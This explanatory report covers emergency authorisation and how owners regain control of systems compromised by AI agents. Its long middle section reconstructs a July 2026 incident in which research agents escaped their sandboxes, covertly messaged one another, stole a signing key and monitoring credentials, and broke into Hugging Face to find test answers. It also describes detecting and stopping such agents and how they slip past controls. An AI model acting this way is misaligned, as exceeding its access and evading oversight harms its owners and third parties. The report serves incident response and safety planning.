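# Emergency authorisation and code words for regaining control of a computing system compromised by AI

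## What emergency authorisation is and when it is needed

Emergency authorisation is permission to override a computing system's normal access controls for a limited time and purpose, under rules its owners set in advance. Owners need it when their usual means of controlling the system has stopped working or is being used by someone else.

Suppose that a company's administrators discover that an AI agent (an AI model that acts through tools, accounts and other software, not only by producing text) has administrator rights over the company's computers. They can't rely on logging in and removing the agent's account, because the agent's rights extend to the central login service they use. The list of administrators on the screen may be false, and a colleague's message approving the removal may be forged. If they delete the account, the agent may create another one a minute later. Before they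 can do anything useful, they have to prove who they are without the login service, get permission from somebody entitled to give it, and go in by a route that the agent does not control.

The company is imaginary, but agents have entered real systems without permission. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have admitted that their models did so during research or security tests. All but OpenAI blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet. OpenAI had notified more than 100 outside organisations by late September 2026. The same predicament can arise without AI. Microsoft reports that its incident responders often work for organisations that have lost control of their login service, partly through misconfiguration and oversight.

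NIST, the US standards agency, includes emergency authorisation in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* under the name "audited override". Each organisation specifies the conditions under which somebody may override the controls and the roles that may do it. NIST's examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens an organisation's ability to carry out its critical work. "Audited" means that the override leaves a record, which, together with the specified conditions and roles, distinguishes it from a back door.

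Account recovery is narrower than emergency authorisation. NIST's *Glossary* defines account recovery as the ability to regain ownership of an account with its information and privileges. People use it when they forget a password, and it depends on a working, trustworthy service to restore the account. Emergency authorisation has to work when the owners can no longer rely on such a service.

### The basic concepts

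Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. Normally one login screen seems to handle both, but in an emergency a person may have one without the other. A managing director may be able to prove her identity but have no right to shut down the payments system, while the duty engineer who has that right cannot prove who he is because the login service is down.

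A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a hardware key or a certificate. A token is a credential that a system issues after login. For a set time, other systems accept it in place of a new login. Older documents use "token" for the thing a person logs in with, such as a device that generates one-time passwords. NIST now calls that an authenticator to avoid confusion.

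Tokens are convenient because the system that receives one can check its digital signature instead of asking the login service about it every time. The login service makes the signature with a secret called the signing key, so anyone who holds that key can make tokens that every other system will accept. SecurityWeek reported that, after a state-backed intrusion, Microsoft moved the signing keys for its own login services into hardware security modules (devices built to sign things without giving up the key) or specially protected virtual machines.

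The control plane is the set of accounts and services that administer a system, as distinct from the work the system does. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes how intruders, whom Microsoft tracks as Storm-2949, stole the contents of a database. They used the control plane to rewrite the database's firewall rules, logged in with credentials they had taken elsewhere, copied the data, and then deleted the rules they had changed. They used the same management features that administrators use and needed no malicious software.

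An out-of-band channel is a means of communication or access that does not pass through the compromised system. Microsoft's *Recovering from systemic identity compromise* suggests ordinary telephone calls, conference lines not connected to the company's network, and end-to-end encrypted messaging for communication. An office telephone that runs on the company's network would not qualify.

Revocation means making a credential invalid before it would expire, and it often does not take effect immediately. NIST points out that after an administrator removes a user from a group, the user may keep access to a file until he or she next tries to open it. A system that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will also go on accepting the token after the login service has revoked it. The basic rules for AI agents are not yet settled. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software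 and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST was still asking how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

Lastly, a fail-closed system stops when its owners lose control of it, and a fail-open system carries on. An electric door lock that stays shut in a power cut is fail-closed; one that releases is fail-open, which most people would prefer in a fire. The choice also applies to human procedures. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI now has an automated monitor that alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule leans towards fail-closed because responders who are still unsure must pause the activity.

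### Three degrees of compromise

How much of this machinery the owners can still use depends on how far the compromise has gone.

In the mildest case, an agent misuses permissions that its owners gave it. Nothing has been stolen, and the login service's record of who holds which rights is still accurate. The owners can rely on their own accounts, on the login records and on revocation, with the delays just described. They can no longer assume that the agent will use its permissions only for their intended purpose, or perhaps that those permissions were narrow. Ordinary administration is usually enough, and emergency authorisation is needed only if the normal approvals would take too long.

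In the next degree of compromise, an intruder or agent has credentials that belong to somebody else. The login service works as designed but accepts the wrong user. The system's owners can still use it to revoke credentials, and its records are still worth reading. But they cannot trust a login or a message from an affected account, and at first they do not know which accounts are affected. They may not know for days that anything is wrong. The Hungarian outlet Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) describes how an AI security tool that a researcher was testing got out of its test environment and into the systems of the American company WorkOS. It got in with an easily guessed identifier meant for software development, which has the same effect on the owners as a stolen credential. The first confirmed access was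 on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished. WorkOS said that the damage was limited to its sales and support systems.

In the most severe compromises, the intruder or agent can create administrators or forge credentials. Microsoft calls this systemic identity compromise, in which an attacker has a foothold in the administration of the login service and can create, change or delete identities and their permissions. If the signing key is not in a hardware security module, the attacker gets that too, and can then impersonate any existing user without knowing the user's password. Changing every password in the company does not prevent this. Microsoft's guidance lists sign-in records in which forged tokens may show up, so its claim that such forgery leaves no traces seems a little strong.

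At that point, the owners can rely only on what never depended on the login service. They can meet in person or talk on outside lines, work from a computer newly set up from a clean source, use credentials they kept offline, and unplug equipment. Microsoft's *Advice for incident responders on recovery from systemic identity compromise* (2020) warns that an attacker may also have compromised hardware or firmware (the software built into a device), which responders must then deal with as well. Microsoft writes that restoring trust after the total compromise of a company's directory of accounts can take "significant time and investment".

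Intruders who steal credentials may also be able to forge their own. Storm-2949 had taken over several employees' accounts and tried to add its own credentials to an application's account, which would have preserved its access after the company recovered the employees' accounts. Microsoft found that the attempt failed because the stolen accounts lacked the necessary permissions. On one virtual machine, however, the same intruders created a new local administrator. The degree of compromise therefore has to be judged system by system, because a company's login service can be sound while intruders control one of its servers. All three degrees appeared in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that agents misused shared credentials it had given them, used others that they found exposed on the internet, and created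 administrator accounts and forged credentials inside OpenAI's own research systems.

The right response also depends on whether the agent will work against it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incidents into accidental ones, which end once somebody breaks the faulty interaction driving them, and adversarial ones, in which the AI adapts to what the responders do. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate, escalating measures against adversaries. He writes about national or global catastrophes, but the distinction also applies within a single company. An agent that misuses its permissions by mistake will stay stopped, while one that holds a signing key and is still pursuing its task may come back under another name.

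### The two errors

Any emergency route can fail by shutting out the rightful owners or by letting in the wrong party. A design that makes one of these failures less likely tends to make the other more likely.

A company keeps an emergency key in a safe. In an emergency, there is a 5% chance that the owners cannot reach the key (for example, because the holder is on a plane or the building is closed) and a 1% chance that an intruder already has a copy. The company considers adding a second key in a second safe, with the same odds. It can set the lock to open with either key or to require both.

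| Arrangement | Owners shut out | Wrong party can get in |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 1% |
| Two keys, either opens the lock | 0.25% | about 2% |
| Two keys, the lock demands both | 9.75% | 0.01% |

If either key is enough, the owners fail only when both keys are out of reach (0.05 × 0.05), but an intruder has two chances instead of one. Requiring both keys makes it harder for an intruder to get in, but the owners fail if either key is out of reach. Neither setting is better in general. A hospital that may need its patient records within minutes would lean towards accepting either key, while a laboratory holding a dangerous model would lean towards requiring both.

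Better keys can reduce both risks below those of the original single key. If the company replaces both keys with a kind that an intruder can copy only 0.1% of the time, and either key is enough to get in, the chance that the company can use neither key is 0.25% and the chance that an intruder can copy at least one is about 0.2%. It is therefore worth paying for better keys before deciding how many to require. These figures also assume that the two keys fail independently, which is often untrue in real systems. Storm-2949 got into one of its victim's digital key stores and in four minutes changed the access settings and read dozens of secrets. If both emergency keys had been in that store, the same break-in could have exposed both.

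Both errors happen in practice, and the first can happen without an attacker. Microsoft describes a company in which every administrator must get approval before using administrator rights. Nobody has named any approvers, so the job falls to whichever administrators are active. Each rule is a sensible precaution on its own, but no administrator is active, so nobody can approve a request.

The opposite error, letting in the wrong party, often happens through a feature built to prevent lockouts. Microsoft believes Storm-2949 got in through the self-service password reset. The intruders started a reset on an employee's behalf and persuaded the employee to approve the security prompts, probably by posing as IT support. They then locked the employee out by removing the employee's phone number and other login methods, and registered their own device. The new administrator account on the virtual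 machine came from a similar tool, meant for administrators who have lost their credentials.

Designers cannot avoid this risk by removing every recovery feature, because the lockouts would return. Microsoft openly accepts the risk in its advice on break-glass accounts, the administrator accounts that a company keeps for emergencies. It recommends exempting them from policies that could block a login in an emergency. To compensate, it recommends hardware keys, fireproof safes and an alarm on every use.

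### The procedure in outline

Regaining control takes six steps. An authorised person declares the emergency, which brings the override rules into force and starts the record. The responders authenticate one another over an out-of-band channel, with hardware keys, in person or with code words agreed beforehand. They enter the system from a clean device, by a route the intruder or agent does not control. They cut off the agent and its credentials, and isolate whatever it may have altered. They rebuild the affected systems from hardware and copies they have reason to trust. Finally, they close the emergency by withdrawing the special permissions, replacing every emergency credential they used and reviewing the record.

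The steps overlap somewhat, since whoever declares the emergency also has to prove their identity to somebody, but the order still matters. Microsoft puts secure communication before any recovery action so that the attacker does not learn of the response by reading the responders' email. A company that restores service too soon can also restore the agent. Gruetzemacher argues that lifting containment before eliminating the threat brings back the original problem, and that an adversarial system may have left dormant copies of itself on other machines in the meantime.

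No single password or button does all of this. A password can let a person in but cannot show that they had authority to enter or repair anything, and a button can stop a program without establishing who pressed it. Axios found that AI companies are instead building layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources the agents run on, partly because powerful AI systems run across many computers and cannot be switched off at a single point. The nearest thing to a button in its survey is a product from the software company Salesforce that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and then blocks the agent's credentials. Salesforce says that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. If so, the product would do much of what is needed to cut the agent off. But if the operator reaches the switch through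 the company's ordinary login service, an agent that controls that service may be able to lock the operator out.

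## How control was regained in the July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI had to regain control of its research systems twice, because the first recovery lasted less than two days. By the time of the second, OpenAI's agents had stolen a signing key and broken into Hugging Face, which was carrying out its own recovery without knowing whose agents had broken in.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access, and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do. But the agents could reach Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from the internet. Many sandboxes shared one Artifactory credential, so OpenAI could not revoke it for one agent without revoking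 it for the others. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere.

The main events ran as follows, with times in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the responders did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left one another messages on Artifactory and used it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
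| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | OpenAI's on-call staff looked into an alert and let the run continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 10–12 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and gained administrator-level access to several groups of its computers | Hugging Face's detection system picked up signs of the intrusion |
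| 13 July | Stole Artifactory's signing key | Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to work inside OpenAI's network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Used the stolen key to become administrators again | OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI removed the agents' accounts, linked the two incidents and disclosed its part |
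| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the models involved, including one version it had missed |

### The first recovery

Staff at OpenAI saw parts of the problem well before anyone acted on it. The internal team made its observation in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was probing the research network for open connections. Responders traced the probing to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

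OpenAI does not give their reasons. Perhaps traffic that resembled an attack seemed normal to them during a test of hacking skill. They do not seem to have known that agents had become administrators of Artifactory the evening before and had created two administrator accounts.

The agents kept their access for another week. Late on 4 July their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down, and responders discovered the intrusion while trying to restore it. They found an unauthorised administrator account, altered settings, and storage areas and plugins that the agents had added. On 5 July the responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the responders opened a security incident.

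The repair was competent but incomplete. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, restricted the requests they could send, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Three early attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website through Artifactory, and by that afternoon they had a new message board on it.

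Revoking credentials could not have prevented this, because the agents got out through flaws that OpenAI had not known about and the new message board required no login.

OpenAI had also left the cause in place, because the restarted test contained the same unsolved tasks. The agents that set up the second message board ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of unofficial messaging. The rebuild wiped the old messages, but whatever the model had learned remained in its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Unlike a human intruder who has been thrown out, the model was still under OpenAI's control, and OpenAI started it again.

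According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know that the message board existed or understand the significance of the agents' communication. The internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders had seen it in June. If the leaders had known all this, they might have asked for more than a repaired package store before letting the agents back in.

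### A stolen signing key

In June the agents had relied on things that responders could find and delete, such as accounts and plugins. On 13 July they used another unknown flaw to run their own code on Artifactory, and took the key it used to sign administrators' tokens. Half an hour later they were using a forged token to list Artifactory's users and permissions.

From then on, deleting an account did not end the agents' access, because they could sign themselves another administrator token. OpenAI points out that they no longer needed to leave anything running on the system between visits. Responders might therefore find no foothold even though the agents could still return at will. To shut the agents out, OpenAI had to replace the signing key or stop using the service that trusted it.

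Other agents could also use the stolen key. The agents that stole it left an encrypted copy in a part of Artifactory's storage that could be read without logging in, along with the means of decrypting it and some code for forging tokens. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test run found this material and made themselves administrators. Stopping only the run that stole the key would not have prevented this.

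The responders were slower than the agents that day. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity connected with Artifactory's permissions. At around 14:43, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store, including the monitoring tool's own credentials. By 16:00 they controlled one of the underlying machines, and they went on to become administrators of the whole cluster (a group of computers managed as one). Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reports no tampering with the monitoring tool, but tampering might have given its responders false information.

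### The second recovery

In the first hours of 20 July, responders started with the activity they could see. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to exchange messages, and terminated six pods (groups of running programs) that models had started. One administrator account, which an agent had created at 16:48 the previous day, lasted about eight hours, until 00:55.

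The counts indicate how much the agents had built, but they don't establish that the agents were locked out. If Artifactory still trusted the stolen key, an agent could have used it to replace the deleted accounts. OpenAI does not mention replacing the key, but it blocked the sandboxes' access to Artifactory and then removed Artifactory from that research environment, so the sandboxes had no such service that could accept a forged token.

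OpenAI also stopped the agents, which it had not done on 5 July. It set ExploitGym to fail on launch and removed it from the list of available tests. It required a stronger sandbox for every job in the affected environment and at first blocked all their outgoing network access. It wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised, and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage.

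By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every job involving the family of research models was shut down and that the weights were locked. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible and of the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. The earlier sweep had missed this checkpoint, which had been receiving little traffic.

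Six days had passed since the report that everything was off. A stop order reaches only listed copies, and an AI company saves many versions of a model during training. OpenAI has since moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and begun to replace the keys that protect the checkpoints.

OpenAI was also more careful about restarting after the second recovery. Cyber evaluations had resumed within two days of the first, but this time OpenAI decided job by job what could run again, subject to network limits, monitoring and review. It did not automatically allow even its lower-risk cyber tests to resume.

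### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face had the harder task in one respect, because it could not switch the agents off. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first noticed the intrusion through an AI-assisted system that separates security signals from everyday noise. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that this system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Consistent with Tech Trenches' account, the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

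The delay mattered because the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Tech Trenches dates the containment to 16 July, but that is when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and wrote that it had responded earlier in the week.

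Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to enter, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which was sensible given what the agents had taken. According to OpenAI, they took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging platform, and one agent used Hugging Face's own signing material to forge a token and download a private file. Responders would be unwise to plan a recovery on a messaging platform when an intruder has credentials for it.

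Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried models hosted by other companies, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), on its own computers. It reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that none of the credentials in the log left the company. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an emergency. The same reasoning applies to any tool that responders need but someone else can refuse them.

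Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its figures of about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the agents had left on a sandbox they used, and compared them with its own records. The total includes only the actions it could recover.

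On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own investigation began only with the alert on 19 July, and for about a day the two companies investigated the same intrusion without knowing it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping stolen material. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and identified this reply as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address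 of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside account.

The connection depended on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had replaced and why, and on OpenAI having saved the agents' files before removing them. Hugging Face had replaced the credentials without waiting to learn who the attacker was, but it could protect only its own systems. The agents kept working inside OpenAI's network for six more days after Hugging Face shut them out.

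### Authority, revocation and rebuilding

Authority was the weakest part of the first recovery. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, eight days before anyone took Artifactory offline, and the people who answered it understood roughly what the agents were doing, but nobody decided to stop them. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, although it is the company's own judgement in hindsight. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had been able and willing to end the run.

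In its new response plan, OpenAI is specifying which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause activity, isolate systems, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart. These rules add to its 30-minute rule for severe alerts. The power to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the power to stop, since the worst decision of the first recovery was probably to resume the tests on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who made that decision.

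Revoking credentials worked best at Hugging Face, where the two credentials no longer gave access to anything by the time OpenAI found them. At OpenAI, revocation was necessary but not sufficient, because the agents had ways in that required no credential and later had a key for creating new ones. Responders therefore have to find out what other means of access an intruder has before they conclude that revoking a list of credentials is enough.

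Rebuilding is similarly limited because a fresh copy of a program contains the same undiscovered flaws as the old one. The agents that returned to the rebuilt Artifactory therefore faced much the same target as before. OpenAI might have done better to keep Artifactory disconnected from the sandboxes until it had tested the rebuilt version against the models it was meant to contain. That would have delayed the evaluations, but the delays that followed were much greater. The second rebuild covered far more of the network, and OpenAI also removed the models.

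One incident is not enough to support general rules. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes it as the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, so there is no earlier case to compare it with. Stopping the run on 27 June might have prevented everything that followed, or another run might have found the same flaws a week later.

Most of the evidence also comes from the two companies, and their accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined how the models behaved but were not asked to assess how well OpenAI recovered.

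The most important limitation of this case is that the agents were not trying to keep OpenAI out. They were looking for answers to a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. OpenAI's responders could log in, give orders and delete accounts throughout. Agents trying to keep control could have used their administrator rights to lock the responders out.

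## Deciding who may declare an emergency and on what evidence

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw roughly what the agents were doing and advised letting them continue. OpenAI has since begun writing rules for deciding how to act on such evidence. Before an alarm goes off, any organisation that runs agents has to decide who may order a stop and on what signal, what happens if nobody answers, and who may end the emergency.

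### Four things to settle in advance

The authority to stop the system should rest with someone who will be at the controls when the alarm comes, usually the engineer on duty rather than a director. One person's decision should normally be enough, because most stops are easier to undo than a break-in. Restarting can wait for several people to approve it.

People who have the power to stop something do not always use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. The steps caught him and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders passed him, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may press. He died ten days later. An engineer looking at an ambiguous alert has better reasons to hesitate than those riders had, since stopping the agent costs money and may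 be a mistake. It helps to name one person who must decide, and to promise in writing that the company will not punish an unnecessary stop made in good faith.

The signal should be a fact that the engineer can check, such as an agent creating an administrator account, because "suspicious behaviour" is too open to dispute. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI is now drafting some, and its examples include attempts to get round a security boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. OpenAI's agents had done all three by mid-July.

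An organisation also has to decide whose reports count, which Perez treats separately from how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI's leaders handled the first recovery without knowing about the message board that another team had seen in May. Customers or outside researchers may be the first to notice an agent, so they need somewhere to report it.

If the engineer does not answer, the alarm should go to a deputy and then, after a fixed time, trigger a default action. The owners have to choose this action separately for each system. A test of an unreleased model can be stopped automatically with little harm, but a hospital's records system probably should not be.

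Aviation has the clearest practice for ending an emergency. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and lifted the ban in November 2020 after specifying the corrections that every aircraft needed before it could fly again. The airlines, which were losing money, did not decide when the danger had passed. OpenAI, by contrast, restarted its cyber evaluations within two days of the first recovery. A sensible rule would require evidence that the specific danger is gone, and give the decision to someone whose own project is not waiting for it.

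### When stopping pays

Suppose that stopping an agent costs a company $200,000 in lost work whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents a loss of $20 million if it is. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, a stop prevents an average loss of *p* × $20 million, which equals the cost of stopping when *p* is 200,000 ÷ 20,000,000, or 1%. At any higher probability, stopping saves more than it costs on average. An engineer who is 95% sure that the alarm is false should therefore still stop the agent, which goes against most people's instincts.

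The rule assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If the agent has already done half the damage, or the order reaches only half of the agent's copies, the stop saves $10 million and the threshold rises to 2%. Waiting for stronger evidence can therefore make the stop less worthwhile.

The 1% is also easy to confuse with the accuracy of the monitor that raises the alarm. Suppose a company makes 10,000 test runs a year, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The company gets nine real alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 1.8% of alarms are real. Stopping at every alarm saves money, since it costs about $102 million and prevents losses of $180 million. But if only one run in 10,000 is dangerous, about 0.18% of the same monitor's alarms are real, and stopping at every alarm loses money.

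Even in the profitable case, the company would stop work nearly ten times a week. The formula doesn't account for how earlier alarms affect people's response to later ones. Staff who have dealt with fifty false alarms are likely to only glance at the next one, and their managers will want a higher threshold. Perez draws on research showing that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires intervention. A better monitor or a cheaper stop would help. If the company can pause one agent and save its work for $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and stopping pays even when dangerous runs are very rare.

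The $200,000 also leaves out the damage a stop can do. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood overnight on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, without knowing that its engine was supplying the air brakes. With no engine running, the brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

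A system may depend on an agent finishing its task. If the agent is halfway through moving a company's customer records between databases, an abrupt stop could leave neither copy usable. The plan for a stop therefore has to specify what condition to leave the system in, and the engineer needs to know this beforehand.

A long stop can also cause losses that outlast it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Few proposals for stopping AI take such losses into account. A California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Perez found only one other proposal that weighed the harm a stop could cause.

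### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI published a rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue an activity after an alert. OpenAI uses automated monitors to examine models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff may end the experiment at once. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

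Spending half an hour on a check is reasonable only if the damage grows slowly enough. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access to a whole cluster in under 13 hours. If a $20 million loss built up evenly over 13 hours, a half-hour delay would cost about $770,000 in a real emergency. If the alarm has a 1.8% chance of being real, the delay costs about $14,000 on average, far less than the $200,000 cost of a stop. Responders should then check first, provided the check clears most false alarms. But the Storm-2949 intruders took only four minutes to change the settings of a key store and read dozens of secrets. If an agent can do most of its damage that quickly, responders have to stop it first and investigate afterwards.

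The rule would probably have helped on 19 July, when OpenAI took more than five hours to begin stopping the runs. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the company's secrets. But it is unclear whether the rule would have applied, because OpenAI describes it as part of its monitoring of models' reasoning, and this alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool.

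"False" also needs a definition. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the alert to a test, but that did not make the alarm false, because the agents really were moving through the network. A tired engineer could easily treat an innocent-sounding explanation as a reason to carry on. The rule would be stronger if it defined an alarm as false only when the reported event did not happen or the agent had permission to do it.

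In August, OpenAI was also building a system to terminate evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short, unspecified period. An agent would then gain nothing by blocking the page, although one that could answer in an engineer's name might still delay the shutdown. A company can usually rerun an evaluation, but a bank would need to think harder before letting an unanswered page shut down its payments.

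### Automatic circuit-breakers and authorised escalation

OpenAI's planned termination is a small circuit-breaker, a mechanism that stops an activity when a measurement crosses a set threshold, without waiting for anyone to agree. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, modelled on stock-market trading halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes similar systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Circuit-breakers are set up beforehand and designed to be reset quickly.

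Under authorised escalation, which Gruetzemacher recommends for dealing with an AI that resists control, people approve each measure deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is over. He arranges both circuit-breakers and escalation in three classes of severity. In the lowest, a circuit-breaker might cut off a program or hold it until a person approves its next step, while escalation starts with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. In the second, regulators order emergency shutdowns or governments close parts of the network. In the highest, officials facing an adversarial AI might switch off electricity supplies and accept catastrophic damage to avert human extinction, a decision few people would want to leave to an automatic trigger.

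Circuit-breakers are fast, and engineers can test them. Gruetzemacher thinks companies can install them now with relatively little political difficulty, whereas severe escalation steps need national-security-level authorisation. But an adversary may discover the threshold that triggers them and stay just below it. People can respond to behaviour that no designer foresaw, provided they have the authority to act and can be reached.

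Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write well-defined escalation protocols and practise them in regular exercises. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. That seems a good reason to put a circuit-breaker ahead of the protocol, because responders may not have time for a chain of approvals.

At the start of an incident, nobody may know whether the agent is making a mistake or working against its owners. A company can let the breaker trip in either case and have people decide what to do next. Resetting the breaker quickly is the dangerous part, because an adversarial agent could then resume. For agents that hold powerful credentials, the breaker should trip automatically but stay open until an authorised person closes it.

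### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

To find out how such decisions go in practice, Perez studied 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements between the models under a fixed procedure and decided many of the hard cases himself.

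He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, the following sources stopped it.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off the system | 34 |
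| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a means of stopping the system but did not use it. These incidents are the closest to OpenAI's position on 27 June, and better rules about who decides might have changed the outcome of some of them. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but someone would first have had to create what was missing, which Perez classed as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

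The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision: technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases and authority in only five. Most of these systems were vehicles and robots. Only six of the 30 were software agents, so the figures are weak evidence of what would happen inside a company's network. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

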